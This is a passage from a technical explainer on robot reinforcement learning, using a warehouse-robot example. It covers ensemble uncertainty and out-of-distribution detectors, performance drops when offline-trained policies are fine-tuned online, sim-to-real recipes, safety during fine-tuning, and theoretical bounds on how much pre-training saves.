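where σ² is the variance before any data and k is the correlation between the two points. With k = 0.9, 19% of the variance remains. With k = 0 all of it does, so far from the data the model returns to its prior, as it did in the two-warehouse argument. The margin of error is only as good as the assumed correlations. For neural networks, Römer and colleagues note, the corresponding calculation is generally intractable.

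The usual substitute is an ensemble. Engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting parameters and measure how much their outputs differ. Five critics might all give the aisle a value within 1 of −60 but give the ramp values of −20, −35, −55, −90 and −130, because the data constrain their estimates only for the aisle.

Out-of-distribution detectors score how much the current situation differs from the training data. They use ensemble disagreement, distance to the nearest logged state, or the error in predicting the next state.

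To act on such a score, engineers need to know what it means. A probability is calibrated if it matches how often the event occurs: of 1,000 actions with a stated 10% chance of failure, about 100 should fail. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench* that disagreement among networks is not a calibrated probability by itself. Römer and colleagues test the weaker claim that a policy succeeds less often at the tasks on which its ensemble disagrees more. Their measure scored between 0.44 and 0.71 for three large robot models, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the rankings by disagreement and by failure rate match perfectly.

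Checking calibration requires outcomes, and there are none from outside the region. The researchers who dealt with the impossible plans got around this by generating 100,000 impossible combinations of state and action for each skill. Their critics disagreed about ten times as much on these as on the training data, and they set the alarm threshold between the two levels. They could do this because they knew beforehand which combinations were impossible, but nobody has such a list for the ramp.

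Another approach sets the threshold from past successful runs, so that few successes trigger an alarm. Rajaprakash and colleagues stress that this works only if later runs resemble the earlier ones. They tested such a detector on a real arm, with new objects, clutter and changed lighting. With π0, it reached an F1 of 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed failures and false alarms. Adding deliberately altered scenes and instructions to its training and calibration data raised this to 0.54, but predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73. With π0-FAST, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for predicting failure every time.

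### When every critic is wrong together

Danesh and colleagues split the average squared error of an ensemble of critics into two parts:

average of (Qᵢ − Q_true)² = variance of the Qᵢ + (mean of the Qᵢ − Q_true)²

Suppose three critics estimate the ramp's value at −19, −20 and −21, but its true value is −500 because the robot falls and blocks the packing station. The variance of the estimates is about 0.7, while the squared error of their mean is 230,400. Only the variance can be measured without driving up the ramp. High disagreement is therefore a reason for caution, but low disagreement is little evidence that the estimates are right. Danesh and colleagues state as a formal result that low variance does not establish that a situation is familiar unless training covered the full range of conditions.

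Critics can easily agree in this way because they share their data and usually their design. The method does not compare a new input with the training inputs. According to *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), it works only if the networks happen to respond differently to unfamiliar inputs, which someone has to test. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that the networks it studied learned different parameters but nearly the same function, and that they kept agreeing when the inputs shifted and their errors grew. Averaging can have a similar effect. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), each ensemble member was an average of several networks. Averaging more networks made the members disagree less, even far from the training data, and made them worse at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

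The information may also be lost before it reaches the critics. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* warns that a network trained to classify images may produce the same internal features for a very unfamiliar picture as for a familiar one. If all the robot's critics share a camera network that gives the ramp the same features as an aisle, comparing their outputs cannot reveal the mistake.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects to using epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. Epistemic uncertainty falls as familiar data accumulate, but unfamiliar inputs still exist. A classifier can become quite certain how to label a picture unlike anything in its training set, so its certainty does not show that the picture is familiar. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* takes the opposite view and does use epistemic uncertainty for detection. For the ramp,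 the objection seems right whenever the network's design closely ties its outputs for the ramp to those for the aisles. More aisle data then reduce every critic's uncertainty about the ramp, whether or not the tie exists in the real warehouse.

Danesh and colleagues address this problem by varying the simulator's settings and adding a term to the training objective that increases the critics' disagreement on data from the altered versions. They tested this on a four-legged ANYmal robot. A cautious default policy first made ten runs on the real robot, and the team computed the critics' disagreement on those recordings. The new policy had trained with up to 1 kilogram added to or taken from the robot's body. Disagreement exceeded the threshold, so they did not approve the policy. After further simulated training with up to 3 kilograms, disagreement fell below the threshold and they approved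 it. The robot then completed 60-second walks on concrete, carpet and terrazzo with a 3-kilogram load. These walks support the approval, but they don't show whether the first policy would have failed. The method also requires a safe policy that can collect data in the new conditions, which for the ramp means a safe way of driving up it.

### How well detectors perform

*OOD-RL-Bench* compares eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft that a trained policy lands on the moon. Mittag and colleagues fitted each detector to 30 normal episodes, then tested it on 20 episodes for each of nine faults, introducing the fault a third of the way through each episode. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a faulty moment a higher score than a normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. Ensemble disagreement averaged 0.720, and the best detector, which compares predicted next states with actual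 ones, averaged 0.874.

Detection varied widely between faults, which the averages don't show. The best detector for sensor noise reached 0.999, while the best for a fault that changed only how the craft responded to its main engine reached 0.636. That fault resembles the unseen oil in the aisle, where everything looks normal until the robot brakes.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports higher scores from a larger study. It tested 15 detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. The paper's own detector scored 0.958, the previous winner 0.917 and ensemble disagreement 0.864. But the comparison includes only the four faults whose strength the researchers could control in all six environments. Three of these alter the recorded observations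 and the fourth is a stuck actuator. The comparison leaves out the fault that had been hardest to detect, so the higher scores do not mean that detectors can now catch it. To catch 95% of faulty moments, the new detector would also flag about 13% of normal ones.

The study also casts doubt on older results. Many detectors' scores drift upwards during an episode even when nothing is wrong. If testers compare late, faulty moments with early, normal ones, the drift can be mistaken for detection. Eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find faults in normal runs because of this drift. Mittag and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each faulty moment with the same moment in a matching normal run. Under this stricter test, one detector's score in the earlier benchmark fell from 0.90 to 0.54.

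For a robot at the foot of a ramp, a detector's timing matters as much as its accuracy. The leading detectors use the next state, so they can raise an alarm only after the robot has acted. Ensemble disagreement can be computed from just the current state and the proposed action, so it can warn in time to prevent the first move, but it is less accurate. The policies in these tests were all fixed, whereas fine-tuning changes both the policy and what counts as normal behaviour. A detector fitted beforehand would presumably need refitting as training went on.

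Detecting unfamiliar situations is also different from predicting failure, because a capable policy succeeds in many situations it has never encountered. Römer and colleagues compared detectors in two simulated benchmarks and on a real arm, with unfamiliar objects such as fruit or a pan in the background. Two detectors that looked only for unusual observations correctly raised no alarm in 58% and 54% of successful runs, and raised false alarms in the rest. A detector based on disagreement between two copies of the policy about what to do correctly raised no alarm in 81%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of that share and the share of failures caught, was 72%, 8 points higher than the best alternative. These figures imply that it caught about 63% of failures.

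## Why performance can fall when fine-tuning begins

So far the policy has stayed fixed while it met unfamiliar situations. Fine-tuning also changes the policy, and the first changes often make it worse, even at tasks it could already do. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) gives the example of a hospital's heating system. The existing controls keep the wards comfortable but waste some energy. An agent that starts from their logs should keep the wards comfortable and gradually use less energy, and no hospital would accept two weeks of cold wards while it learns.

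Wang and colleagues sort the explanations in the literature into three groups. Training on new experience may overwrite what the network learned from the log (catastrophic forgetting). The new experience may differ so much from the log that bootstrapping produces large errors. Or the critic may have overestimated some values during offline training, and the errors spread once the agent goes online. These explanations overlap, and a single fall in performance can involve all of them.

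### One exploratory step

Wang and colleagues use a toy example with two states to show what overestimation can do. The version here is set in the warehouse, with numbers added for illustration. State s₀ is the junction, where the robot can take the aisle (a₀) or drive up the ramp (a₁). State s₁ is the top of the ramp. The critic correctly values the aisle at −60. Conservative training has pushed the ramp's value at the junction down to −90 because no robot in the logs chose it.

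The top of the ramp is not in the log, so offline training never updates any value there. Conservative methods are conservative only about states in their data. Suppose the critic's estimate for driving on from s₁ happens to be −10, while the true value is −100 because the far side is so steep that the robot has to creep down it.

As long as the robot picks the action with the highest value, it takes the aisle and nothing goes wrong. Then it explores and drives up the ramp, which takes 5 seconds. The value of driving on from the top is −10, so the training target for the ramp is −5 − 10 = −15. If each update moves a value halfway to its target, the ramp's value at the junction rises from −90 to −52.5, which is better than the aisle's −60. Driving on from the top then takes another 100 seconds, so the value of that action falls from −10 to −55.

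| Trip | Route | Ramp's value at the junction after the trip | Value of driving on from the top after the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ramp, as exploration | −52.5 | −55 |
| 2 | Ramp, as the best-looking action | −56.3 | −77.5 |
| 3 | Ramp, as the best-looking action | −69.4 | −88.8 |
| 4 | Aisle | −69.4 | −88.8 |

On trips 2 and 3 the robot takes 105 seconds instead of 60, although the aisle has not changed and the critic's value for it was already correct. Training corrects the error quickly here because there is only one unseen state. A robot with cameras can encounter thousands of them, each with an arbitrary value. All the values also depend on the same network parameters, so an update for the ramp can change the value of the aisle.

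Keeping the robot away from unseen states would prevent this, but it would also stop the robot from finding a shortcut. If the far side of the ramp had been gentle, the same exploratory step would have led to an improvement.

### How far performance falls

Wang and colleagues measured such falls on D4RL, a public collection of recorded data from simulated tasks. They used three simulated robots that learn to run or hop: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They pre-trained most of the policies with InAC, an offline method that gives no probability to actions the logged policy would never take. For fine-tuning they switched to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), one of the two algorithms that taught the Open Ant to walk, which has no such restriction. They averaged the results over 15 runs and defined degradation as

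(min(p₁, p₂, …) − p₀) / p₀

where p₀ is the return of the offline policy before fine-tuning, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the returns during it. A policy that starts at 100 and has a worst return of 20 scores −80%. The formula assumes positive returns (with the warehouse robot's negative ones the sign would flip). It also picks out the single worst return, so a policy with variable results gets a negative score even if fine-tuning never changes it. That makes it more useful for comparing algorithms than for estimating a typical loss.

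The first test started from near-optimal policies trained on expert data. It included plain SAC and three methods reported in earlier work to give some protection against a fall in performance. Policy Expansion keeps a frozen copy of the offline policy and chooses between its actions and those of a learning copy. PROTO penalises large changes to the policy. The third combines conservative pre-training with an ensemble of ten critics. Every method, including plain SAC, lost performance in at least one of the two environments.

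Next, the researchers varied the quality of the pre-training data and fine-tuned with SAC. In HalfCheetah, the better policies fell further. In Hopper and Walker2d, every policy dropped to a nearly random level before recovering. In every case, the pre-trained agents eventually outperformed SAC without offline training. However, they also kept the logged data in their replay buffers, so part of this advantage may come from the data and not from the pre-trained networks.

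To look for the cause, Wang and colleagues took 1,000 states from the expert data and used the original critic to score the policy's actions before fine-tuning and after 10,000 updates. SAC had shifted towards actions that the original critic scored highly but the offline policy had avoided. InAC generally had not when it continued online. This supports overestimation as a cause. But all 1,000 states came from the log, so the test shows overestimated actions only in states the log contains, while the toy example involves a state missing from it.

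Recovery can be fairly quick. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 24 simulated runs of a method that switches among several pre-trained policies. Half of the runs regained their initial performance within about 12,000 steps, and all of them did within 38,000. On a robot that acts ten times a second, that would take 20 minutes and a little over an hour, respectively. The paper also compared three methods, and for all of them the average drop in performance was larger in an environment with stronger gravity, more friction and altered rewards than in the unchanged one.

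There is less evidence about the large models that now control many robots. *Robo-ValueRL* (2026) notes that recent systems for fine-tuning vision-language-action models mainly report final performance, which hides any early fall.

### The price of caution

If performance falls because the offline restriction is lifted, keeping the restriction might prevent the fall. Wang and colleagues kept it while training three offline algorithms, InAC, IQL and AWAC, online. All three largely avoided the fall, though IQL did so less reliably than the others. But in a couple of environments, SAC ended up performing far better than all three, despite its early losses.

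Performance can fall even when the fine-tuning method is cautious. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) found that fine-tuning with IQL lowered performance in most of the simulated locomotion tasks tested, contrary to earlier reports. In Hopper, performance dropped sharply, then recovered, but passed its starting level only by the end of a million-step run, so a shorter experiment would have recorded a failure.

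Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, covering 63 combinations of task, data and pre-training method. In 32 of these, the pre-trained policy performed clearly better than the data it came from. For these cases, they compared two ways to protect the policy: keeping the offline penalty during fine-tuning, or dropping it and letting the unchanged policy collect 5,000 steps of new experience before any update. Keeping the penalty limited the early fall in performance but also restricted later improvement, and dropping it worked better in 27 of the 32 cases. Keeping the penalty worked better only where the policy was already close to optimal and had little to gain.

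An agent can also guard against one critic's overestimate by using an ensemble of critics and taking the lowest of their values. In HalfCheetah and Walker2d, Wang and colleagues found that agents with ten critics lost performance quickly and had not regained their initial level after 700,000 steps. With two critics, the early fall was severe, but the agents learned faster and ended with better policies. The minimum of ten values was so far below the true returns that the underestimate itself misled the policy. In Hopper, however, more critics helped. When the agents used the median instead of the minimum, ten critics sped up learning but did not reduce the fall. How pessimistic the value estimates should be depends on the true returns, which are usually unknown before deployment.

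Some loss of performance may be hard to avoid for any method that gradually changes one policy into another. To test this, Wang and colleagues blended each initial policy with the final policy that SAC reached from it. In one case, both policies performed well, but a blend of 70% initial and 30% final performed at a nearly random level. Performance was near optimal again only when the final policy's share exceeded about 80%. An agent can avoid such blends by keeping two separate policies and switching between them.

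### Automatic Jump-Start

An earlier method called Jump-Start uses a guide policy, which is the offline policy, and an exploration policy, which begins as a copy of the guide and learns online. In each episode, the guide acts for the first h steps and the exploration policy acts for the rest. h starts at almost the full length of the episode and shrinks as learning goes well.

The handover starts at the end of the delivery and moves earlier because early mistakes can do more harm. If the warehouse robot tries something new in the first second of a 60-second delivery, it may spend the remaining 59 seconds somewhere unfamiliar, whereas in the last second there is little return left to lose.

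The original method decides when h may shrink by comparing recent returns with the best earlier ones, allowing a set tolerance. Wang and colleagues found that near-optimal policies needed a small tolerance and mediocre ones a large one. To find the right tolerance, engineers would have to try several in the real environment, which for the hospital means experimenting with the heating while patients are there. Wang and colleagues also tried shrinking h on timetables fixed in advance, with three different shapes and several speeds for each, but all of them led to severe falls in performance.

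Their own algorithm, Automatic Jump-Start, replaces the tolerance with an estimate of how well the current mixture of policies would perform. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, train an evaluator on the log. The evaluator is a network like a critic, and its average value over the logged starting states gives an initial estimate, v_init.
2. Run an episode, with the guide for the first h steps and the exploration policy after that.
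3. Update the exploration policy with SAC and the guide with the more cautious InAC, and train the evaluator further on the new data.
4. Estimate the value v of the current mixture from the same starting states. If v ≥ v_init, reduce h by 2T/j, where T is the maximum length of an episode and j is the planned number of episodes. Otherwise leave h as it is.

With 500 planned episodes of 1,000 steps each, h shrinks by at most 4 steps at a time, so the exploration policy cannot take over completely before episode 250. If performance drops after a reduction, the algorithm pauses further reductions but never increases h again.

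Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm on the three simulated robots with three levels of data quality each, using default settings and 15 runs per combination. Its worst returns were only slightly worse than those of cautious InAC, and it improved more. Its final improvement was close to SAC's, but its performance dropped much less during fine-tuning. Versions of the original Jump-Start with zero tolerance had slightly smaller drops but also improved less. In HalfCheetah, the exploration policy took over quickly when the offline policy was mediocre, but its share settled below 100 of the 1,000 steps when the offline policy was near-optimal.

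These are good results for an algorithm that needs no tuning on the real system, though all of them come from simulation. The main weakness is that the evaluator learns by bootstrapping from the same log as the critic. It can therefore also overestimate the value of states missing from the log, which would let the handover proceed when it should stop. New data from each episode should correct such errors, but only after the robot has visited those states.

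### The downward spiral

If a policy was trained in a simulator, the sim-to-real gap may also make its critic's values wrong from the first step, even in situations the policy has practised thousands of times. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can grow into a "downward spiral", a term others also use. The critic overestimates some actions, the policy shifts towards them, and the robot reaches states that its training covered even less well. The new experience enters the replay buffer and changes which values fit the buffer best, so the critic is out of date again when it next guides the policy.

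The effect appears in a simulated race car whose physics differ slightly from those the policy trained on. With standard SAC, overestimates became widespread as performance fell, while most errors stayed close to zero with the modified training.

Their analysis treats the critic as chasing a moving target. Let φ be the critic's parameters, and φ* the parameters at which it would settle if the policy and the contents of the replay buffer stopped changing. The critic's error is e = φ − φ*. New data move φ*, and so does every change to the policy. Suppose that each critic update shrinks the error to at most a fraction q of its size, with q below 1. After M updates with the policy held still,

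remaining error ≤ q^M · ‖e‖

where ‖e‖ is the size of the initial error. The policy then makes its own update, which differs from the one that a settled critic would have produced by at most

β · C · q^M · ‖e‖

Here β is the policy's learning rate (its step size), and C measures how strongly the policy's update depends on the critic's parameters.

If q, the fraction of the critic's error that can remain after each update, is 0.9, then 90% of the error can remain when the policy changes after every critic update. After two updates, 81% can remain, and after 20, about 12%. Engineers can therefore change the policy less often, in smaller steps, or both. How much the extra critic updates help depends on q, which engineers do not normally know. If q is 0.99, about 82% of the error can remain after 20 updates.

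The bound is approximate and holds when the critic is close to converging. It also measures the distance to the critic that best fits the replay buffer, and that critic may be wrong about anything not in the buffer.

### A spiral in the other direction

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, also found a downward spiral, but it came from values that were too low, in agents that discard their log when fine-tuning starts. Online, the robot soon reaches states where conservative training has lowered the value of its next action, and that low value enters the training targets. Suppose the robot swerves around a pallet in the aisle, and the critic values its next move at −200 because no logged robot ever made it. The target for a state 5 seconds earlier is then −205, although the delivery is going well. A few such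 updates can push the aisle's estimated value below that of routes that really are bad.

On a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of two conservative methods dropped to almost zero and never recovered. The success rate of Cal-QL, which is designed to give values a more realistic scale before fine-tuning, dropped and recovered but hardly rose above its starting level. Zhou and colleagues call a drop "unlearning" if it may be temporary and "forgetting" if recovery is nearly impossible. The temporary drop on Hopper in the SAC experiments is an example of unlearning. Zhou and colleagues think some unlearning may be unavoidable, because in tasks with rare rewards a tiny change in an action can decide whether an attempt succeeds.

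The critics in these experiments fitted the new data well throughout, but their errors on the old data grew, so engineers who watch only the error on recent experience would miss the problem. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned without the old data. In one example, the pre-trained policy was worse than its data. The squared bootstrapping error on the old data passed 1,000 within the first 100,000 steps, and the values diverged. In another, the policy was better than its data, and the error peaked near 100 without the values diverging.

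Zhou and colleagues propose the remedy that did well in the 32 cases above. In a warm-up phase, the frozen policy collects about 5,000 steps of experience, so the critic's first updates use data from the policy's own behavior. On a real Franka arm inserting pegs into a frame, this method raised success from 13 in 20 attempts to 20 in 20 within 18 minutes, including 11 for the warm-up. In simulation, performance still dipped at the start but recovered quickly. Other methods replace or supplement the old critic. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, adds a new one.

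### More than 100 training runs on real robots

As and colleagues then did more than 100 training runs with SAC on three physical robots to test which choices matter on hardware. A Franka arm had to find a cube with a camera, grasp it and lift it to a target. A four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow joystick commands. A fast remote-controlled car had to park at a given spot. All three policies worked in simulation and did worse in reality.

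| Robot | Main fault of the simulator-trained policy | Without a warm start | With a warm start, but a policy update after every critic update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | Reached the cube but often failed to grasp and lift it | Learned successfully | Failed to improve |
| Unitree Go1 | Walked less stably | Performance dropped significantly | Failed to improve |
| Race car | Overshot the parking spot | Performance dropped significantly | Failed to improve |

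Updating the policy after every critic update is a common default, but it failed on every robot. The version that worked updated the policy once per 20 critic updates, with a learning rate of 0.00001. At 1,250 critic updates per episode, that is 62 policy updates instead of 1,250. The failing version also used the same learning rate for the policy and the critic, so the comparison does not show whether the less frequent updates or the smaller steps mattered more. According to the analysis, both should help.

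As in the peg experiment, the frozen policy collected data for a warm start, taking 5,000 steps on the arm and the Go1 and 1,250 on the car. Learning was also stable when, instead of using a warm start, the researchers began with half of each training batch from the simulator and phased this out over five episodes. All three robots learned faster when they could reuse real data from earlier training runs. Old data make the contents of the replay buffer change more gradually, which in the analysis makes the critic's target move more slowly. However, the longer an agent relies on old data, the more slowly it adapts to the real machine.

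The breadth of pre-training also mattered. Two Go1 policies, one trained across 8,192 randomised environments in parallel and the other across 128, performed about equally well in simulation. On the real robot, the policy trained across 128 was less stable and earned much less reward.

Sometimes performance falls simply because engineers load only part of the saved training state. SAC computes its training targets with a second, slowly changing copy of the critic. As and colleagues found that if engineers load the pre-trained critic but forget this copy, the targets are inconsistent and the policy unlearns. Leaving out the saved state of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters, can also change the results substantially.

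With the full recipe, the arm reached almost perfect success after about ten minutes of training, including resets. The car parked faster and more precisely after 20 trials. Three runs per condition are too few to show how often the recipe would fail. People reset the robots and looked after safety throughout, and the measure of success was reward.

### Lower reward and broken safety limits

A fall in reward isn't always dangerous. If the warehouse robot forgets how to take corners quickly, deliveries take longer but nobody gets hurt. A policy can also become unsafe while its reward rises. The forklift habit of overtaking before a blind corner saves seconds on every trip, so a learner that picks it up earns more reward until the first crash. In the hospital, energy use could fall steadily while the wards get too cold.

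A drop in reward leads to a safety breach when the robot loses a skill that also kept it safe. In Hopper and Walker2d, an episode ends when the simulated robot falls over, so a score close to a random policy's mostly means that the robot is falling. A real legged robot would physically fall in the same way. HalfCheetah's episodes continue regardless of what the robot does, so a low score may only mean that it runs badly.

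Overestimated values can also turn one risky visit into several. In the toy example, a single exploratory step led the robot to take the ramp three times in a row. If each trip carried a 5% chance of tipping over, the chance of at least one accident would be 14%. The robot would not learn of the danger from its reward in time, because near misses carry no penalty.

Safety can also get worse while reward stays the same. The safe region changes with every update, so safety tests on the pre-trained policy may no longer apply, even if deliveries still take 60 seconds.

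An accident usually lowers reward. For example, a robot that tips over in front of the packing station delivers nothing until somebody lifts it. But returns drop only after the accident, so a rule that pauses learning when they drop cannot prevent the first one.

Automatic Jump-Start first gives the learning policy control at the end of each episode, where there is least return to lose. This order protects reward but could be wrong for safety. In the warehouse, a delivery ends with the approach to the packing station, where people stand. An operator concerned about injuries would want the robot to practise in an empty aisle first.

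Some methods therefore track safety cost separately during fine-tuning. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) predicts the cost of a real robot's next few steps and hands control to a recovery policy if the prediction exceeds a threshold. Fine-tuning can also improve safety. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), an agent learned from human judgements what counts as unsafe. On two simulated tasks, adding online training brought the agent's cost closer to the permitted limit than offline training alone did, because the learned cost then matched the real requirements better.

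The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends putting a safety layer around a pre-trained policy when it goes online, or limiting how much it may control. The paper that measured recovery times suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback during early fine-tuning. The fallback should restore the reward whenever the new policy does badly. It prevents accidents only if it takes over while the robot is still in its recoverable set, and a robot halfway down a wet ramp may already have left that set.

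## How much learning pre-training saves, in theory

An early fall in performance matters less if the pre-trained robot still needs far fewer real deliveries than an untrained one to become good at its job. For simplified problems, theorists have worked out how large this saving is guaranteed to be. In these problems, an episode, such as one delivery, lasts exactly H steps, and then the robot starts again. There are S states and A actions, few enough to list in a table, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1.

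### Regret, sample complexity and concentrability

Sample complexity is the number of episodes a learner needs before it can name a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible. It ignores how well the learner does in the meantime. Regret measures exactly that:

Regret(N) = (V* − V₁) + (V* − V₂) + … + (V* − V_N)

V* is the expected return of the best policy, and V₁, V₂ and so on are the expected returns of the policies the learner follows in the first episode, the second and so on. If the best policy earns 50 per delivery and the robot's first four policies earn 40, 45, 48 and 50, its regret over those four deliveries is 10 + 5 + 2 + 0 = 17.

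How much pre-training helps depends on the reference policy, which is the policy that produced the log or the pre-trained policy itself. Theorists rate it by its concentrability coefficient:

C* = the largest value of d*(s, a) / d_ref(s, a) over all steps, states and actions

Here d*(s, a) is the probability that the best policy is in state s and takes action a at a given step, and d_ref(s, a) is the same probability for the reference policy. C* is 1 if the two policies behave identically, and it grows as the reference policy becomes less likely to do what the best policy does often. If the best policy takes the ramp and the reference policy never does, C* is infinite, however well the reference policy covers the aisles. This is because C* is a maximum, so it depends only on the worst-covered state and action.

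### The better of two plain options

Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Finetuning*, compare two simple ways to learn. The first ignores exploration: run the reference policy, record what happens, and apply pessimistic offline learning to the record. For small ε, this takes about H³SC*/ε² episodes, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The second ignores the reference policy and learns online from scratch, which takes about H³SA/ε² episodes. One might expect a method that combines the two to do better than either. Xie and colleagues prove that in the worst case none can, because every method needs at least

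constant · H³S · min(C*, A) / ε²

episodes. With 10 actions and a C* of 4, a good reference policy therefore cuts the number of episodes by at most 60%, again leaving out constants. With a C* of 100, it need not save anything.

The proof uses a task in which the robot faces a separate puzzle at each step and in each state. Each puzzle has A buttons, one of which is slightly better than the rest. The reference policy presses the first K buttons equally often, where K is the smaller of C* and A, and the best button is always one of these K. Knowing the reference policy therefore rules out the other buttons but doesn't show which of the K is best, so the learner has to try all K.

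Episodes that the robot spends running the reference policy count towards this total. The theorem covers all the experience a learner needs, so an owner who already has years of logs could still need much less new experience. The owner can't tell from the theorem which of the two options to pick, because that depends on whether C* is below A, and C* depends on the best policy, which nobody knows yet.

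Xie and colleagues suspect that their own assumption causes the result. A finite C* means that the reference policy already visits everything the best policy needs, which leaves little for exploration to add. They therefore also study a reference policy that is good only up to step h of each episode. Their method follows it that far, explores from there on, and then uses offline learning for the first part. It needs about

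[H²hSC + (H − h)³SAC²] / ε²

episodes, where C is the concentrability coefficient for the first h steps. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, the reference policy is good for the first 90, C is 2 and there are 10 actions. The expression in brackets is then 1.84 million times S, compared with 10 million times S for learning from scratch, a saving of more than fivefold. Pure offline learning has no guarantee here at all. The owner could make the reference policy act at random in the last ten steps so that it covers everything, but its C* could then be of the order of 10¹⁰.

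### Logs with gaps

The ramp is a different kind of gap because it can come at any point in a delivery. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) handles such gaps by relaxing C*. The log may lack some states and actions, provided that the best policy takes at most a share σ of its steps there. C*(σ) is the concentrability coefficient of what remains. If the best policy takes one step in 1,000 where the log has no data, and the log covers everything else at least half as often as the best policy does, then C*(0) is infinite but C*(0.001) is at most 2.

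Their method first estimates how often different policies would visit each state and action. It then explores with two policies, one that imitates the log and one that seeks out whatever is hard to reach, and finally applies pessimistic offline learning to all the data. It finds a policy within ε of the best if, up to constants and logarithms,

offline + online episodes ≥ H³S · C*(σ) / ε²

online episodes ≥ H³SA · min(Hσ, 1) / ε²

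The log can supply most of what the first condition requires. The second condition determines how much the robot must still learn for itself. Hσ is the average number of steps per delivery that the best policy spends in places the log doesn't cover, and the smaller it is, the more pre-training can save. Suppose the best policy uses the ramp only when the aisle is blocked, on one delivery in 50, and spends five steps on it. Hσ is then 0.1, and the robot needs a tenth of the online episodes it would need from scratch. But if the ramp is the better route on every delivery, Hσ is at least 1, and the theorem doesn't guarantee any saving in online episodes.

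Li and colleagues explain why this is consistent with the lower bound, which concerns the worst problem among all those with a given C*. In that problem the reference policy is equally uninformative about every puzzle, so setting aside a few states and actions would not help. In many other problems, C* is large or infinite only because the reference policy rarely or never covers a small set of states and actions. Li and colleagues use this structure, which a single number such as C* cannot express. They also count online and offline episodes separately.

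The guarantee holds only once the number of online episodes exceeds a threshold, which in the proof grows as H¹⁸S¹⁴A¹⁴, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Even with two of each, that expression comes to about 70 trillion. The method presumably works with far fewer episodes, but the theorem doesn't establish a saving for any number that a robot could run.

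The exploration stage also does not take reward into account. Tan, Fan and Wei (2024), in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Breaks Sample Size Barriers in Linear MDPs*, point out that this is unacceptable where performance matters during learning, as it does for a doctor treating patients. In such cases the goal is to limit regret.

### An example with 500 pairs

There is a much simpler method for minimizing regret. In *A Natural Extension To Online Algorithms For Hybrid RL With Limited Coverage*, Tan and Xu (2024) put the whole log into the replay buffer and run an ordinary optimistic algorithm. Unlike the pessimistic methods used in offline training, this algorithm follows the value estimate that predicts the highest return among all those that fit the data so far. If the ramp turns out badly, that estimate no longer fits and the algorithm switches to another.

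To analyse the method, Tan and Xu divide the states and actions into a covered and an uncovered part and bound the regret on each:

Regret ≲ √(βH⁴ · N_on · (N_on / N_off) · c_off) + √(βH⁴ · N_on · c_on)

N_on and N_off are the numbers of online and offline episodes, and β depends on how rich the set of possible value estimates is. c_off measures how thinly the logged data is spread over the covered part. c_on measures how hard the uncovered part is to learn online, and in a problem small enough for a table it is roughly the number of uncovered state-action pairs. The algorithm doesn't need the boundary between the two parts as an input. The bound holds for every way of drawing that boundary, including the most favourable one.

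Suppose there are 500 state-action pairs, 50 of which the log does not cover, and far more offline than online episodes. The first term is then small. With a million logged episodes, 1,000 online ones and a c_off of 450, for instance, it is about a tenth of the second. Without the log, all 500 pairs would count as uncovered, so the log reduces c_on from 500 to 50. Because the second term is proportional to the square root of c_on, the regret bound falls by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The average regret per episode is proportional to √(c_on / N_on), so the bound requires a tenth as many episodes to bring it below a given level, for example about 1,000 deliveries instead of 10,000.

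The robot still has to learn the 50 uncovered pairs by trying them. The log removes the need to try the other 450, but it can hardly help with these 50, because two environments that differ only in the uncovered pairs can produce identical logs.

This example compares Tan and Xu's bound with a log to the same bound without one. The bound is loose. Even with only 50 uncovered pairs, it is about 7H times as high as the best bound for learning from scratch, or about 700 times for deliveries of 100 steps. The example therefore shows that a log improves the guarantee for this type of algorithm, but not that the algorithm then beats every one that starts without a log.

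Tan and colleagues obtain the stronger result for problems in which rewards and transition probabilities depend linearly on d known features of each state and action. Their algorithm also starts from the log and then explores optimistically. When logged episodes are plentiful, its regret grows as √(d · d_on · H³ · N_on), where d_on is the number of feature dimensions the log does not cover. No algorithm without a log can guarantee a rate better than √(d² · H³ · N_on). If the log covers 90 of 100 dimensions, the bound is again about 3.2 times lower, this time compared with the best possible guarantee without a log. The proof requires at least on the order of d¹³H¹⁴ logged episodes and as many online ones, so this result too applies only to very long training.

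An optimistic learner with a log may also leave the covered region more readily than one without. Tan and Xu tested this in a simulated forest with four states, where the agent decides each year whether to cut the trees or let them grow. When the log came from a poor policy, the agent with the log explored the uncovered pairs more, and the covered ones less, than the agent without it. When the log came from the best policy, the pattern reversed. The method is efficient because it fills the gaps in the log, and in the warehouse that would mean early trips up the ramp.

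### The value of recorded mistakes

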